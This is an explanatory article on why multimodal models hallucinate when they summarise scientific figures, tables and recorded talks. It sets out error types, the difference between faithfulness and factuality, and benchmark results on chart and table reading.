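# Hallucination and factual inconsistency when multimodal models summarise scientific figures, tables and terms

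## The task and what counts as a hallucination

Large multimodal models are language models that take images, and sometimes audio or video, as input alongside text. People use them to summarise scientific material such as charts, tables of results, conference posters, whole papers and recorded talks. The summaries are fluent, but they sometimes contain a number, comparison or conclusion that the material does not support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, whether the model invented it or distorted something in the material. The material being summarised is the source, and a summary that agrees with its source is factually consistent. Many papers call such a summary "faithful".

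### Four forms of the task

In figure captioning, the model receives one image, such as a line chart, with an instruction and sometimes the paragraphs of the paper that discuss the figure. It then writes a sentence or a short paragraph. Table description is similar, but the model may receive the table as a picture or as text with its rows and columns marked. It then writes a few sentences that pick out the main results.

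A poster or a paper mixes prose with several figures and tables. The model receives images of the pages, the text, or both, and returns a summary about as long as an abstract. If the file contains only images, a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program may extract the text first.

For a recorded talk, the model usually receives the video and a transcript. According to a prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the summary should read like an abstract, draw on the slides and demonstrations as well as the speech, and keep technical terms and reported values exactly as they appear. It should contain no conclusion that is missing from both the video and the transcript. Under that rule, a number on a slide counts as part of the source even if the speaker never mentions it.

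The prompt belongs to VISTA, a collection of about 18,600 conference talks that *What Is That Talk About?* (2025) introduced. The talks average 6.8 minutes, and each comes with its paper's abstract, which averages about 193 tokens (words or pieces of words). The older AVIATE collection, from *See, Hear, Read* (2021), also pairs talks with abstracts and uses transcripts from a speech-recognition program. Both collections treat the abstract as the reference summary, the human-written text that researchers compare with the model's output.

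An abstract summarises the paper, however, and a speaker with seven minutes may skip things the abstract includes. A sentence can therefore match the reference summary but have no support in the talk. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) name this kind of mismatch as the main way training data causes hallucination. Training on reference texts that contain information missing from their sources can encourage a model to add unsupported information.

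### How a model turns an image into text

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual design, which joins three parts:

1. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers that represent its visual features.
2. An interface maps those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. Some interfaces, such as the one in the open model LLaVA, transform the encoder's features directly. Others, such as Q-Former, use a set of trained "queries" to extract information from the picture.
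3. The language model takes the result together with the instruction and writes the summary one token at a time.

In symbols, if *v* is the converted image, *x* the instruction and *y*₁, *y*₂, … the tokens of the summary, the model gives a summary the probability

*P*(*y* | *v*, *x*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*y*ₜ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Each token depends on the image and on all the text the model has already written. Training raises the probability of the correct next token in example texts. As Bai and colleagues point out, this objective does not supervise the sequence as a whole, so training does not test whether a finished sentence agrees with the image.

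Information can be lost in the first two steps. Even a strong encoder may lose detail, such as a tick label in a chart or the difference between two shades of blue. Bai and colleagues say that query-based interfaces inevitably lose some fine-grained information. Direct projection keeps most of it, but the resulting image features can differ in form from the language model's representation of words, which makes them harder for the model to use.

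Models invent content mostly in the third step. The language model is usually much larger than the encoder, and what it learned from text can override the image. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a red banana in a photograph as yellow. Objects that often occur together cause similar errors. A model shown a kitchen with a refrigerator is prone to answer "yes" when asked whether there is a microwave, even if there is none. As the text grows, the model's attention also shifts from the image to its own earlier words, so later sentences reflect the image less closely.

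When the source is a recorded talk, information can be lost at two more points before it reaches the language model. Systems commonly sample frames from the video, so a slide shown briefly may never reach the encoder, and speech recognition can get a word wrong. AVIATE's automatic transcripts were checked against manual transcripts of 300 randomly chosen videos.

Much of the research that Bai and colleagues review used photographs of everyday scenes. This account plausibly applies to charts and tables too, but that needs to be tested separately. The three-part design best describes open models from 2023 and 2024. Some developers train a single system on text and images from the start, as Google did with the first Gemini, and do not publish the details. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes text, images, video and speech as input and returns text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon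 is the new #1* (2026), but that description does not show where inside the system a misread number would arise.

### Consistency with the source and truth about the world

The word "hallucination" has two meanings in this literature. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "nonfactual" text, which world knowledge does not support, from "unfaithful" text, which departs from the input. FaithBench is a collection of summaries in which experts marked hallucinations in the second sense. In the paper's example, the passage being summarised says that water has a smell, so a summary that describes water as odourless is a hallucination even though the description is factually correct.

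*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between "factuality" and "faithfulness". But Ji and colleagues note that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, and so use "factuality" to mean faithfulness. Readers therefore have to check which standard a "factuality score" uses. For a summary of a scientific paper, the source is the right standard, because the reader wants to know what the paper reports, including its errors.

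A summary can contain contradicted statements, which conflict with the source, or unsupported statements, which the source gives no grounds to accept or reject. Ji and colleagues show both with a basketball table that lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. A generated report that gives the record as 18–4 contradicts the table. A report that Houston "has won two straight games" is unsupported because the table does not give the order of results.

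It is not always clear whether a summary contradicts a passage or is only unsupported by it. Huang and colleagues give a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a summary that places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". They count this as a conflict, but a stricter reader could call it unsupported, since a lake region may contain mountains.

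An invented table shows how the categories work together. It holds two methods and their scores on one test:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A | 82.1 |
| B | 79.4 |

Suppose the researchers mistyped the second score and Method B really reached 89.4%. Suppose also that Method A runs faster than Method B and that both had the same training data. The model receives only the table, which contains none of this information.

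| Sentence in the summary | Relation to the table | True about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Method A scored 82.1%. | Consistent | Yes |
| Method A scored 2.7 points more than Method B. | Consistent | No |
| Method B scored higher than Method A. | Contradicted | Yes |
| Method A scored 79.4%. | Contradicted | No |
| Method A runs faster than Method B. | Unsupported | Yes |
| Method A had more training data than Method B. | Unsupported | No |

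The third sentence, like the odourless water example, is true but still a hallucination. The second is not a hallucination, even though the table does not print the number 2.7. Subtraction yields that number, so if the table is correct, the sentence must be correct too. This relation is called entailment. A consistent summary must be entailed by its source, but it need not copy the source's words. Small changes of wording can break entailment. "Method A scored 2.7% higher" is wrong if the reader takes it as a relative gain, which would be 3.4%, but right if the reader takes it loosely to mean percentage points.

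None of these labels identifies the cause of an error. An incorrect claim such as "Method A scored 79.4%" could come from an encoder that failed to keep the rows separate, or from a language model that received the right numbers but matched one to the wrong method.

Unsupported statements that happen to be true are the hardest to classify. Bao and colleagues call a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it and a reader would accept it, "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is one, and "unwanted" otherwise. Their benchmark, FaithBench, contains 660 summaries by ten models from 2024. The passages summarised are ones on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so hallucination rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use. The ranking of models depends on which categories are counted. GPT-4o had the lowest rate when only unwanted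 hallucinations were counted, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did when all three categories were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate, but its rate rose to 84% with questionable and benign ones included, which tied it for seventh.

There is a good case for using the broad count in scientific summaries, because a reader who sees "Method A runs faster" in a summary of the table will take it as one of the paper's findings and may cite the paper for it.

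A summary can leave out important information without hallucinating. If a table compares two methods, a summary that says only "Method A scored 82.1%" omits Method B but is consistent with the table. Bai and colleagues list missing objects as one of two ways in which a description can fail to match an image, but add that studies of hallucination rarely focus on them, partly because human judges mind a false detail more than a missing one. Every summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only when the reader needed the missing information, as someone choosing between the two methods would need the second score. Measuring only consistency misses such faults and favours summaries that say little, such as "The table compares two methods", which contains no hallucination but is almost useless.

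### Wrong guesses from memory

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for new models, but this rate does not measure how much of what a model writes about a paper is false. In October 2026 the firm reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

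They come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed to measure recall. The model receives a difficult factual question with no document and no search tool, along with an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades the answer. With *i* incorrect answers, *p* partially correct ones and *a* questions that the model declined to answer,

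hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, and the share among all questions is much smaller. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11% on the remaining 42%, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 5% of all questions. The same calculation with Claude Opus 5.5's published score and rate gives about 17%.

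Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps this formula but drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version, compared with 6,000 in the 2025 paper, so rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The test supplies no source, so it cannot measure whether answers are consistent with one. Jackson and colleagues contrast their approach with tests that look for contradictions of the input. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model with excellent recall might "correct" the passage about water, which would be a hallucination in the FaithBench sense. A model that guesses freely in a quiz might still copy both scores from the table without error.

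A model that guesses when its memory fails might plausibly also guess when an axis label is too small to read, but AA-Omniscience cannot be used to test this because it includes no axis labels. Another benchmark on Artificial Analysis's list is more relevant. For its legal tasks, the firm checks each finished document against the source files and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

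## How models misread charts and other figures

A chart shows numbers as positions, lengths and colours, and a model that describes the chart has to turn them back into numbers and words. Suppose a line chart plots the accuracy of two methods over ten rounds of training. Method A is the blue line, Method B is the orange one, and a legend in the corner gives their names. To write "Method A reaches 82% by round ten and finishes ahead", a reader goes through five steps, each with its own kind of error:

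1. **Find the marks.** The reader picks out the two lines from the gridlines and from each other. If a model overlooks a faint or partly hidden line, the summary omits a method or names the wrong one as the best.
2. **Match them to the legend.** Blue means Method A. If a model swaps the colours, it gives Method A's results to Method B. Every number in the sentence is then on the chart, but the sentence is false.
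3. **Project them onto the axes.** The blue line's height at round ten falls between the ticks for 80 and 85. A model may report 84, or skip a tick and report 87. If it takes a logarithmic axis for an ordinary one, the number can be wrong by a large factor.
4. **Compare the values.** Errors here reverse a ranking or turn a fall into a rise.
5. **Put the result in words.** A model may call a slight rise "sharp", or add a cause that the chart does not show.

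Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If a model confuses the two lines when reading the legend, it can do everything else correctly and still conclude that the wrong line shows the better result. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) catalogues chart-reading failures, including direct misreadings, such as reporting 40 for a point level with 50 on the axis, and indirect ones. In an indirect misreading, the model never states the misread value but draws a comparison that makes sense only if it misread one.

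Models may not necessarily follow these steps in order, but some of the steps have counterparts inside them. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) gave two small open models pairs of bar charts that differed in one respect, such as the height of one bar. They copied the model's internal state for a small region of the first chart into its processing of the second, then measured how far its preference moved back towards the first chart's answer. Copying the region around the top of the bar restored 78% of that preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% in InternVL3.5-8B, compared with only 33% and 49% for the unchanged body of the bar. The models could also combine a bar height copied from one chart with an axis scale copied from another, so they seem to represent the two separately.

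Those experiments covered only charts that both models had read correctly. On the full set of 5,932 questions about plain, computer-drawn bar charts, both models gave the exact value about 97% of the time. The axis caused the most trouble. When Niu and colleagues changed a bar's height, the legend or the category labels, the models read both the original and the altered chart correctly in about 95% of pairs, but this fell to 72% for Qwen and 85% for InternVL when the axis scale was changed.

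### Error types and rates in 2023

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sorted the errors by how they appear in the finished text. Their dataset, CHOCOLATE, contains machine-written chart captions in which people marked the errors. They illustrate the error types with a chart of voter turnout among white, Hispanic and Asian Americans in midterm elections from 1986 to 2014.

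| Error type | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Asian turnout was 20.4% in 1990 | The number |
| Label | Asians had the highest turnout | The group |
| Trend | Turnout rose overall | The direction |
| Magnitude | Turnout fell sharply | The size of the change |
| Out-of-context | Vietnamese had the highest turnout among Asians | The chart does not divide Asians into smaller groups |

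The first four examples contradict the chart, and the last is unsupported. The error types do not match the five steps exactly, because a value error can come from misreading the axis or from correctly reading the wrong group's line. The scheme also has categories for nonsense, such as strings of stray symbols, and for bad grammar, which does not count as a factual error.

The study tested six systems. ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart are small models that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. In the fourth system, a program called DePlot turned the chart into a table, and GPT-4 wrote the caption from the table. The other two were general models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard. Each system captioned 100 random charts from VisText, a collection of fairly simple charts, and 100 from the Pew Research Center. After removing empty outputs, the researchers had 1,187 captions.

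Seven crowd workers who had passed qualification tests marked the errors. Their agreement on whether a sentence was consistent with its chart was 0.63 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found factual errors in 2,762 of 5,323 sentences, or 52%, and in 82.06% of the captions.

| System | VisText: sentences wrong | VisText: captions with an error | Pew: sentences wrong | Pew: captions with an error |
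|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartT5 | 74% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| MatCha | 61% | 67% | 83% | 98% |
| UniChart | 43% | 48% | 79% | 97% |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 51% | 90% | 45% | 83% |
| Bard | 70% | 99% | 43% | 94% |
| GPT-4V | 37% | 83% | 18% | 50% |

The caption rate is higher because one bad sentence is enough to spoil a caption. If each sentence is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a caption of *n* sentences contains an error with probability

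1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.52 and an average of about 4.5 sentences per caption, the formula predicts that roughly 96% of captions contain an error, well above the observed 82%. Part of the gap comes from differences in caption length. UniChart's VisText captions averaged 1.6 sentences and Bard's 8.6, and shorter captions have fewer sentences that could contain an error. Applying the formula separately to each system and collection lowers the prediction to about 91%.

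Most of the remaining gap probably comes from errors clustering in the same captions. GPT-4V wrote almost eight sentences per Pew caption and got 18% of them wrong. If those errors were independent, 79% of its captions would have contained at least one. Only 50% did, and those averaged nearly three wrong sentences each. One would expect this if some charts are much harder than others, or if one misread legend causes errors in several sentences.

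The error rate per caption therefore penalises systems that write more. Half of UniChart's VisText captions were free of errors, compared with one of Bard's 96 captions, but the gap was much smaller when errors were counted by sentence. These rates are for systems from 2023 and are far too high for current models.

### Printed values

GPT-4V and Bard did better on the Pew charts, while the three fine-tuned models did better on VisText. Pew's charts have more complicated layouts, but they often print each value next to its bar or point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the general models were good at using printed numbers, while the fine-tuned models had learned to work out values from the axis. In a sample of GPT-4V's captions, 8% of the sentences that mentioned values in Pew charts contained a wrong one, compared with 40% for VisText.

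The two collections differ in too many ways for this to be conclusive. The researchers also charted one set of numbers with and without printed values, and GPT-4V described the labelled version more accurately, but that is a single example. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 bar, line and pie charts, each drawn both ways. The model's values were off by less than 2% on average when the chart printed them, and by more when it did not. This supports the first half of the explanation, about general models. The difference matters for scientific papers because a line chart with hundreds of points cannot print every value, so the model has to estimate them from the axis.

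### Where newer models go wrong

*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) tests each stage of chart reading separately. It uses computer-generated charts, with separate questions about what the legend says, which marks an entry refers to, what value a mark has, and how values compare. The last column below gives the share of cases in which the model answered every question in the chain correctly.

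| Model | Reading the legend | Matching it to marks | Reading values | Reasoning | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 84% | 78% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 75% | 48% | 54% | 31% |

Accuracy generally falls from one step to the next, but where it falls most depends on the model. Qwen's largest drop is between reading the legend and matching it to the marks, whereas Gemini matches them fairly well but then misreads the values. Many apparent reasoning failures result from errors in earlier steps. In cases where the earlier answers were correct, Gemini's reasoning score is 80%, compared with 54% overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 85%, compared with 74%.

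Models can also give a right answer without matching legend entries to the marks on the chart, because legends often list lines in the order they appear there. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to rank lines and other marks, and rearranged the legend without changing the data. The model's accuracy was 58% when the two orders agreed and 30% when they differed. When the orders differed, 36% of its answers gave the entry's position in the legend. In bar, pie and area charts, accuracy at matching and reading marks also depended on how the groups were distinguished. It was 80% with colours and 50% with hatching and dots.

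Professional charts cause similar errors. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 charts used in medicine, engineering, finance and science, with questions written by people who work with them. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, answered correctly in 45% of attempts. On a Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands of different widths, every model found the widest band entering one sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. On a growth chart, one model followed the correct curve but read 101.5 cm, where the experts accepted 100 to 101 cm.

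More reasoning raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median change across all 12 was only 4.5 points. Garre and colleagues observed that models reasoning at greater length often continued from a misread value when they should have looked at the chart again.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one leading model failed it, so the 45% does not measure how often models read ordinary charts correctly. On *HakushoBench* (2026), which uses charts and tables from Japanese government white papers, Gemini 3 Pro got only 6–7% of the questions wrong. The benchmark's researchers examined 50 of those errors and found that 22 were faults in the reference answers or the grading, which puts the true error rate between 3% and 4%. Of the 28 real errors, 22 were failures of perception.

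Models can also misjudge what the evidence in a chart supports. *DataVista* (2026) tested models on videos that present data in charts and sorted 120 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers by type of error. In 37%, the model had misread a value or a piece of text, as when it gave sales of a games console as 45 million instead of about 20 million. In 37.5%, it had misjudged what the evidence supported. Arithmetic mistakes made up less than 1%. In a summary, misjudging the evidence would produce a conclusion that goes beyond numbers the model had read correctly.

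In all these tests, models answer questions, whereas a summariser has to choose what to write. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to summarising. Seven models each described 896 charts from research papers, mostly in computer science, using at least 150 words per chart. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked the statements against each chart. GPT-5.4 got 95.0% of its statements right, Gemini 3 Flash 94.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 87.1% and the open model Llama 4 Scout 73.5%. The models often confused which colour stood for which category and misread bars and lines that had no printed values.

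These charts were harder than average because the researchers had removed the simple ones, but the best models still did far better than the 2023 systems. Even at an error rate of 5% per statement, the formula above gives a description with 20 statements a 64% chance of containing at least one error if errors are independent. The chance is lower if errors cluster, as they did in CHOCOLATE.

### Questions about things the chart does not show

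Out-of-context errors need a different kind of test, because the model has to notice that information is missing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, wrote 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers, using OpenAI's o4-mini for the drafts and people to check them. The questions fall into 12 categories, which combine three types of question with four relations to the chart. A question can ask for a fact, for reasoning or for an open-ended judgement. For the chart of Methods A and B, the four relations would look like this:

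- **Normal:** "What accuracy did Method A reach?"
- **Inexistent:** "What accuracy did Method C reach?"
- **Contradictory:** "Method B finished ahead of Method A. What was its final accuracy?"
- **Irrelevant:** "How much rain fell in May?"

The scores give the percentage of answers without a hallucination, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Normal | Inexistent | Contradictory | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
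| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51 | 70 | 19 | 65 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 31 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 67 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

GPT-5-mini had the best score of the tested models on normal questions but usually failed to point out when a question made no sense for the chart. Several open models scored zero on contradictory questions. More than three-quarters of the questions are unanswerable, so the overall score mainly reflects whether a model points out the problem. A model also fails if it answers an irrelevant question from general knowledge, even if the answer is true.

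In ChartHal, Wang and colleagues gave the models no hint that a question might be unanswerable, because they think such a hint makes models too ready to decline. They tested its effect on the unanswerable questions from CharXiv, an older chart test. With an added instruction to say when a question could not be answered, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 1% to 76%, and the 7B version's from 18% to 57%. The instruction is still an easy precaution for someone writing a prompt, although a test made up only of unanswerable questions cannot show how many answerable ones the model would start refusing.

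People who want a summary seldom ask about a nonexistent Method C, but they can still ask about something the chart lacks. This happens when they use a standard prompt that requests "the main trend, the error bars and the statistical significance" for a chart with no error bars.

Some later models are much better at declining questions when a figure lacks the information needed to answer them. When LegendBench hid that information, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 95% of the questions, while the older GPT-4.1-mini declined 4%. But the result depends heavily on the set-up. Qwen3.5-27B declined 77% in the main test. In a separate experiment, it declined only 18% when Zhang and colleagues removed the whole legend, and 2% when they removed only the entry that the question was about. A partly visible legend seems to give the model enough to guess from.

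### Figures that are not charts

Many scientific figures have no axes or legend. To describe a microscope image, a model has to recognise the sample and know which features matter, and the image alone often does not contain that information. For *MMSCI*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 742,000 figures from *Nature Communications* across 72 subjects. About half are charts, and the rest include microscope images, maps, molecular structures and diagrams.

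In the captioning test, models wrote captions from either the figure alone or the figure and the paper's abstract. GPT-4o then split 200 of each model's captions into small statements and rated how far the published caption supported each one. The score, out of 100, is the average of these ratings, reduced for very short captions.

| Model | Figure only | Figure and abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 18.9 |
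| GPT-4V | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned on MMSci | 18.2 | 20.6 |

The reference summary here is the published caption, so a model loses points for correctly describing a detail that the caption omits. A score of 13 therefore does not mean that 87% of the statements were hallucinations. A model also loses points for leaving out information that is in the caption but not visible in the figure, such as how the researchers prepared a sample. The abstract supplies some of that background, so the gains in the last column may come more from the added text than from better reading of the figure.

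The same models did far better when they only had to recognise a correct description. Given one panel of a figure and four captions, GPT-4o chose the right caption 87% of the time. Specialists with doctorates, who had a suggested limit of one minute per question, scored 72%. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between the two tasks is a reason not to treat success on multiple-choice questions as evidence that a model can write a reliable caption.

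### Repairing a caption through a table

In the CHOCOLATE study, Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the captions automatically, using a two-stage method called C2TFEC. A fine-tuned version of UniChart first converts the chart into a table. GPT-4, which receives only text, then compares the caption with the table, explains the errors it finds and rewrites the caption with as few changes as possible.

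One caption about voters' concerns wrongly named crime and rising prices as the two most important issues, at 44% and 40%. GPT-4V tried to correct the caption from the chart image but only changed the order of the items. C2TFEC replaced them with the correct answers, health at 47% and the environment at 39%.

The researchers divided the captions into three groups by the kind of system that wrote them and scored each group with a different automatic checker, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

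| Captions written by | Before | Corrected by GPT-4V | Corrected by C2TFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V and Bard | 31.1 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 23.5 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuned models | 43.1 | 76.6 | 81.1 |

GPT-4V's lead in the middle row is doubtful because GPT-4V also did the checking there and tended to favour its own corrections. Human raters compared C2TFEC with GPT-4V on 30 charts from each group. Captions corrected by C2TFEC had about half the error rate of those corrected by GPT-4V, and almost no trend errors, but GPT-4V was better at removing out-of-context statements.

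This design is weak because GPT-4 never receives the chart and is instructed to assume that the table is accurate. If the first stage reads 79 as 97, GPT-4 will "correct" a caption that rightly says 79, and its explanation will look sound to anyone who checks it against the table. When the researchers used DePlot for the first stage, the score for the middle group went from 23.5 to 22.5, so the correction achieved nothing. GPT-4 had originally written those captions from DePlot's tables, so checking them against similar tables was unlikely to expose the mistakes.

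However, when the researchers replaced the extracted tables for the VisText charts with the true data, the scores rose by less than 1.5 points in every group. C2TFEC's tables for these charts were already fairly accurate, scoring 84 out of 100 compared with 16 for DePlot's. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from the rewriting stage, or the automatic checkers were too crude to detect the improvement. The researchers could not make the same replacement for the Pew charts because the true data were not available.

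A separate reading stage helps only if it is more accurate than the model it assists. ChartHal tests Woodpecker, a correction method that uses object-detection software to check a model's answers. Woodpecker raised the score of the weak model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 4 to 11 but lowered that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 54 to 51.

Newer models may have less need for a table extracted from the chart. In a small trial, Wang and colleagues, the ChartFI team, compared ways of finding errors in 16 chart descriptions. Showing a model the chart and the description together worked best. Extracting a table and writing code to check the description against it did worse, because of mistakes in both the tables and the code.

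## How models misread tables

A table prints its values, so a model does not have to estimate them from an axis. It still has to find the right cell, because a number's meaning depends on its row and column. A model can receive a table in two forms, which allow different errors.

If the table is an image, such as a screenshot of a page, the image encoder has to read the digits and preserve their arrangement. If the table is text, the model receives the characters directly but still has to work out which column each cell belongs to, and in a long string of text a value can be far from its column heading.

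Text is the safer form when it comes from the authors' own file. When only a PDF is available, a program has to rebuild the table from the page. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, note that the program may misread or omit cells, shift rows against columns, flatten headings that span several columns, and lose colour and shading. The output may still look like a normal table, so the model has no sign that anything is wrong.

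### Four steps from cell to sentence

*Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables* (Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, 2021) introduced SciGen, a collection of tables from computer science papers. The SciGen table below gives the percentage accuracy of four systems on two tests of ellipsis, which means leaving out words that a reader can supply.

| System | Verb phrase | Inflection |
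|---|---|---|
| CADec | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| concat | 76.6 | 76.2 |
| s-hier-to-2.tied | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| baseline | 28.4 | 53.0 |

To describe this table, a model has to recognise the cells, locate their rows and columns, compute or compare, and state the result. These invented sentences each go wrong at one step:

| Step | Faulty sentence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | CADec scored 60.0% on verb phrases. | The model misread 80.0. |
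| Locate | CADec scored 76.6% on verb phrases. | The number belongs to concat. |
| Compute or compare | CADec beat the baseline by 41.6 points on verb phrases. | The difference is 51.6. |
| State | CADec was the most accurate system on both tests. | It came first only on verb phrases. |

A recognition error often produces a number that is not in the table, so a reader can catch it by searching for the number. Location errors are harder to spot because the number does appear in the table.

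Supplying a table as text does not fully prevent wrong digits. In Moosavi and colleagues' tests, the language model BART received a table as text, but its output still included a score of 75.6%, which does not appear in the table.

### Which step fails most often

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues sorted 405 errors by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that received the tables as images. They also sorted the errors of a version they had fine-tuned to read tables and cite the cells it used.

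| Cause | Qwen3-VL-8B | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed a cell | 57 | 42 |
| Took a value from the wrong row, column or heading | 27 | 18 |
| Ignored or misjudged a colour | 83 | 68 |
| Reasoned wrongly from the right cells | 199 | 133 |
| Misunderstood the question | 39 | 29 |
| Total | 405 | 290 |

The first three causes are failures of perception and account for 167 of the original model's errors, or 41%. But about a quarter of the questions came from a separate test with randomly coloured cells, which few results tables have. Without the colour errors, perception accounts for 84 of 322 errors, or 26%. A language model assigned the causes for the ordinary questions, so the boundaries between categories are approximate. The tables in those questions came from Wikipedia, financial reports and mathematical word problems, not scientific papers.

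Perception caused a larger share of the errors that Nguyen and Okatani (2026) examined in *CoReTab*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a short program for each question, then ran the program to get the answer. In samples of 100 errors per task, the model had extracted the wrong cell content in 72 for question answering, 76 for fact checking and 94 for questions about the table's structure. These counts include both misreading a cell and picking the wrong one. For question answering, the researchers mainly blame small text in large tables and difficult layouts.

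The two studies differ partly because Nguyen and Okatani's program did the arithmetic, which removed many of the errors that a model makes when it calculates in words. Nguyen and Okatani also limited each image to 1,024 tokens, which probably made small text harder to read, and most of their tables were non-scientific.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the role of perception directly by connecting each of two image encoders to the same language model. On questions about financial reports, accuracy was 57.8% with a general encoder and 72.2% with one that had further training on documents and tables. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts, the two versions scored almost the same, 79.8% and 79.6%, so about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. The better encoder therefore helped the model find the facts but did not change how well it reasoned from them.

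However, better table reading did not always lead to better answers. When Jiang and colleagues trained only Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder on tables, its average score on tests of table structure rose from 46.9 to 53.5, but its accuracy in answering questions stayed at 76.1%. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when they trained the language model as well. Training the language model without the encoder training gave 84.5%, so most of the gain came from teaching the language model to use the encoder's output.

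### Large and untidy tables

*WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) tests models on much harder tables. It has 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables from the web. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9% and was the only one of 21 models to pass 50%. Kimi K2.5 scored 49.9%, GPT-5.2 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%. Nearly all the models examined made most of their errors in locating or recognising cells.

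Accuracy fell as questions required more table cells. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 84% of questions that needed one cell and 57% of those that needed more than 30. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A summary sentence such as "CADec beat every other system on every test" can require a model to check a whole table, so models are more likely to get broad claims wrong than single values.

A cell's position also affected accuracy. In a separate test with 2,489 cells from 50 spreadsheets, models generally retrieved values best near the top left and less well in lower rows and columns further to the right, though several improved slightly in the bottom row. If the same pattern holds for scientific tables, models could misread important results, since authors often put their own method near the bottom and an overall average on the right.

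WildTableBench contains mostly everyday tables, such as staff rosters, price lists and timetables. About 16% belong to "Education & Science", but that category also includes class schedules and attendance records. The researchers also selected for complicated tables. Newer models did much better from images alone on the simpler tables that Jiang and colleagues used (87.0% for GPT-5.5, 86.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 83.6% for Claude Sonnet 5).

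### Tables from chemistry journals

ChemTable consists of 1,382 tables that Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected from chemistry journals for *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Recognition and Understanding over Chemical Tables*. Many list reaction conditions and yields, and some contain drawings of molecules in their cells.

The seven models in the recognition test scored between 92 and 96 out of 100 when copying out a table's layout, but did far worse at finding a single cell. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned the right value 34% of the time when given a row and column number, and found the right position 53% of the time when given a value. The gap may be because copying a table in order does not require counting rows.

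People seldom need row numbers in a summary, so these two scores probably overstate the problem. Other questions are closer to summarising. These tests used mostly the same models, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 3.7.

| Task | Lowest model score | Highest model score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare values | 67 | 98 | 100 |
| Find the highest or lowest value | 61 | 94 | 100 |
| Analyse a trend | 56 | 89 | 98 |
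| Calculate a sum | 24 | 64 | 100 |
| Calculate an average | 23 | 73 | 98 |
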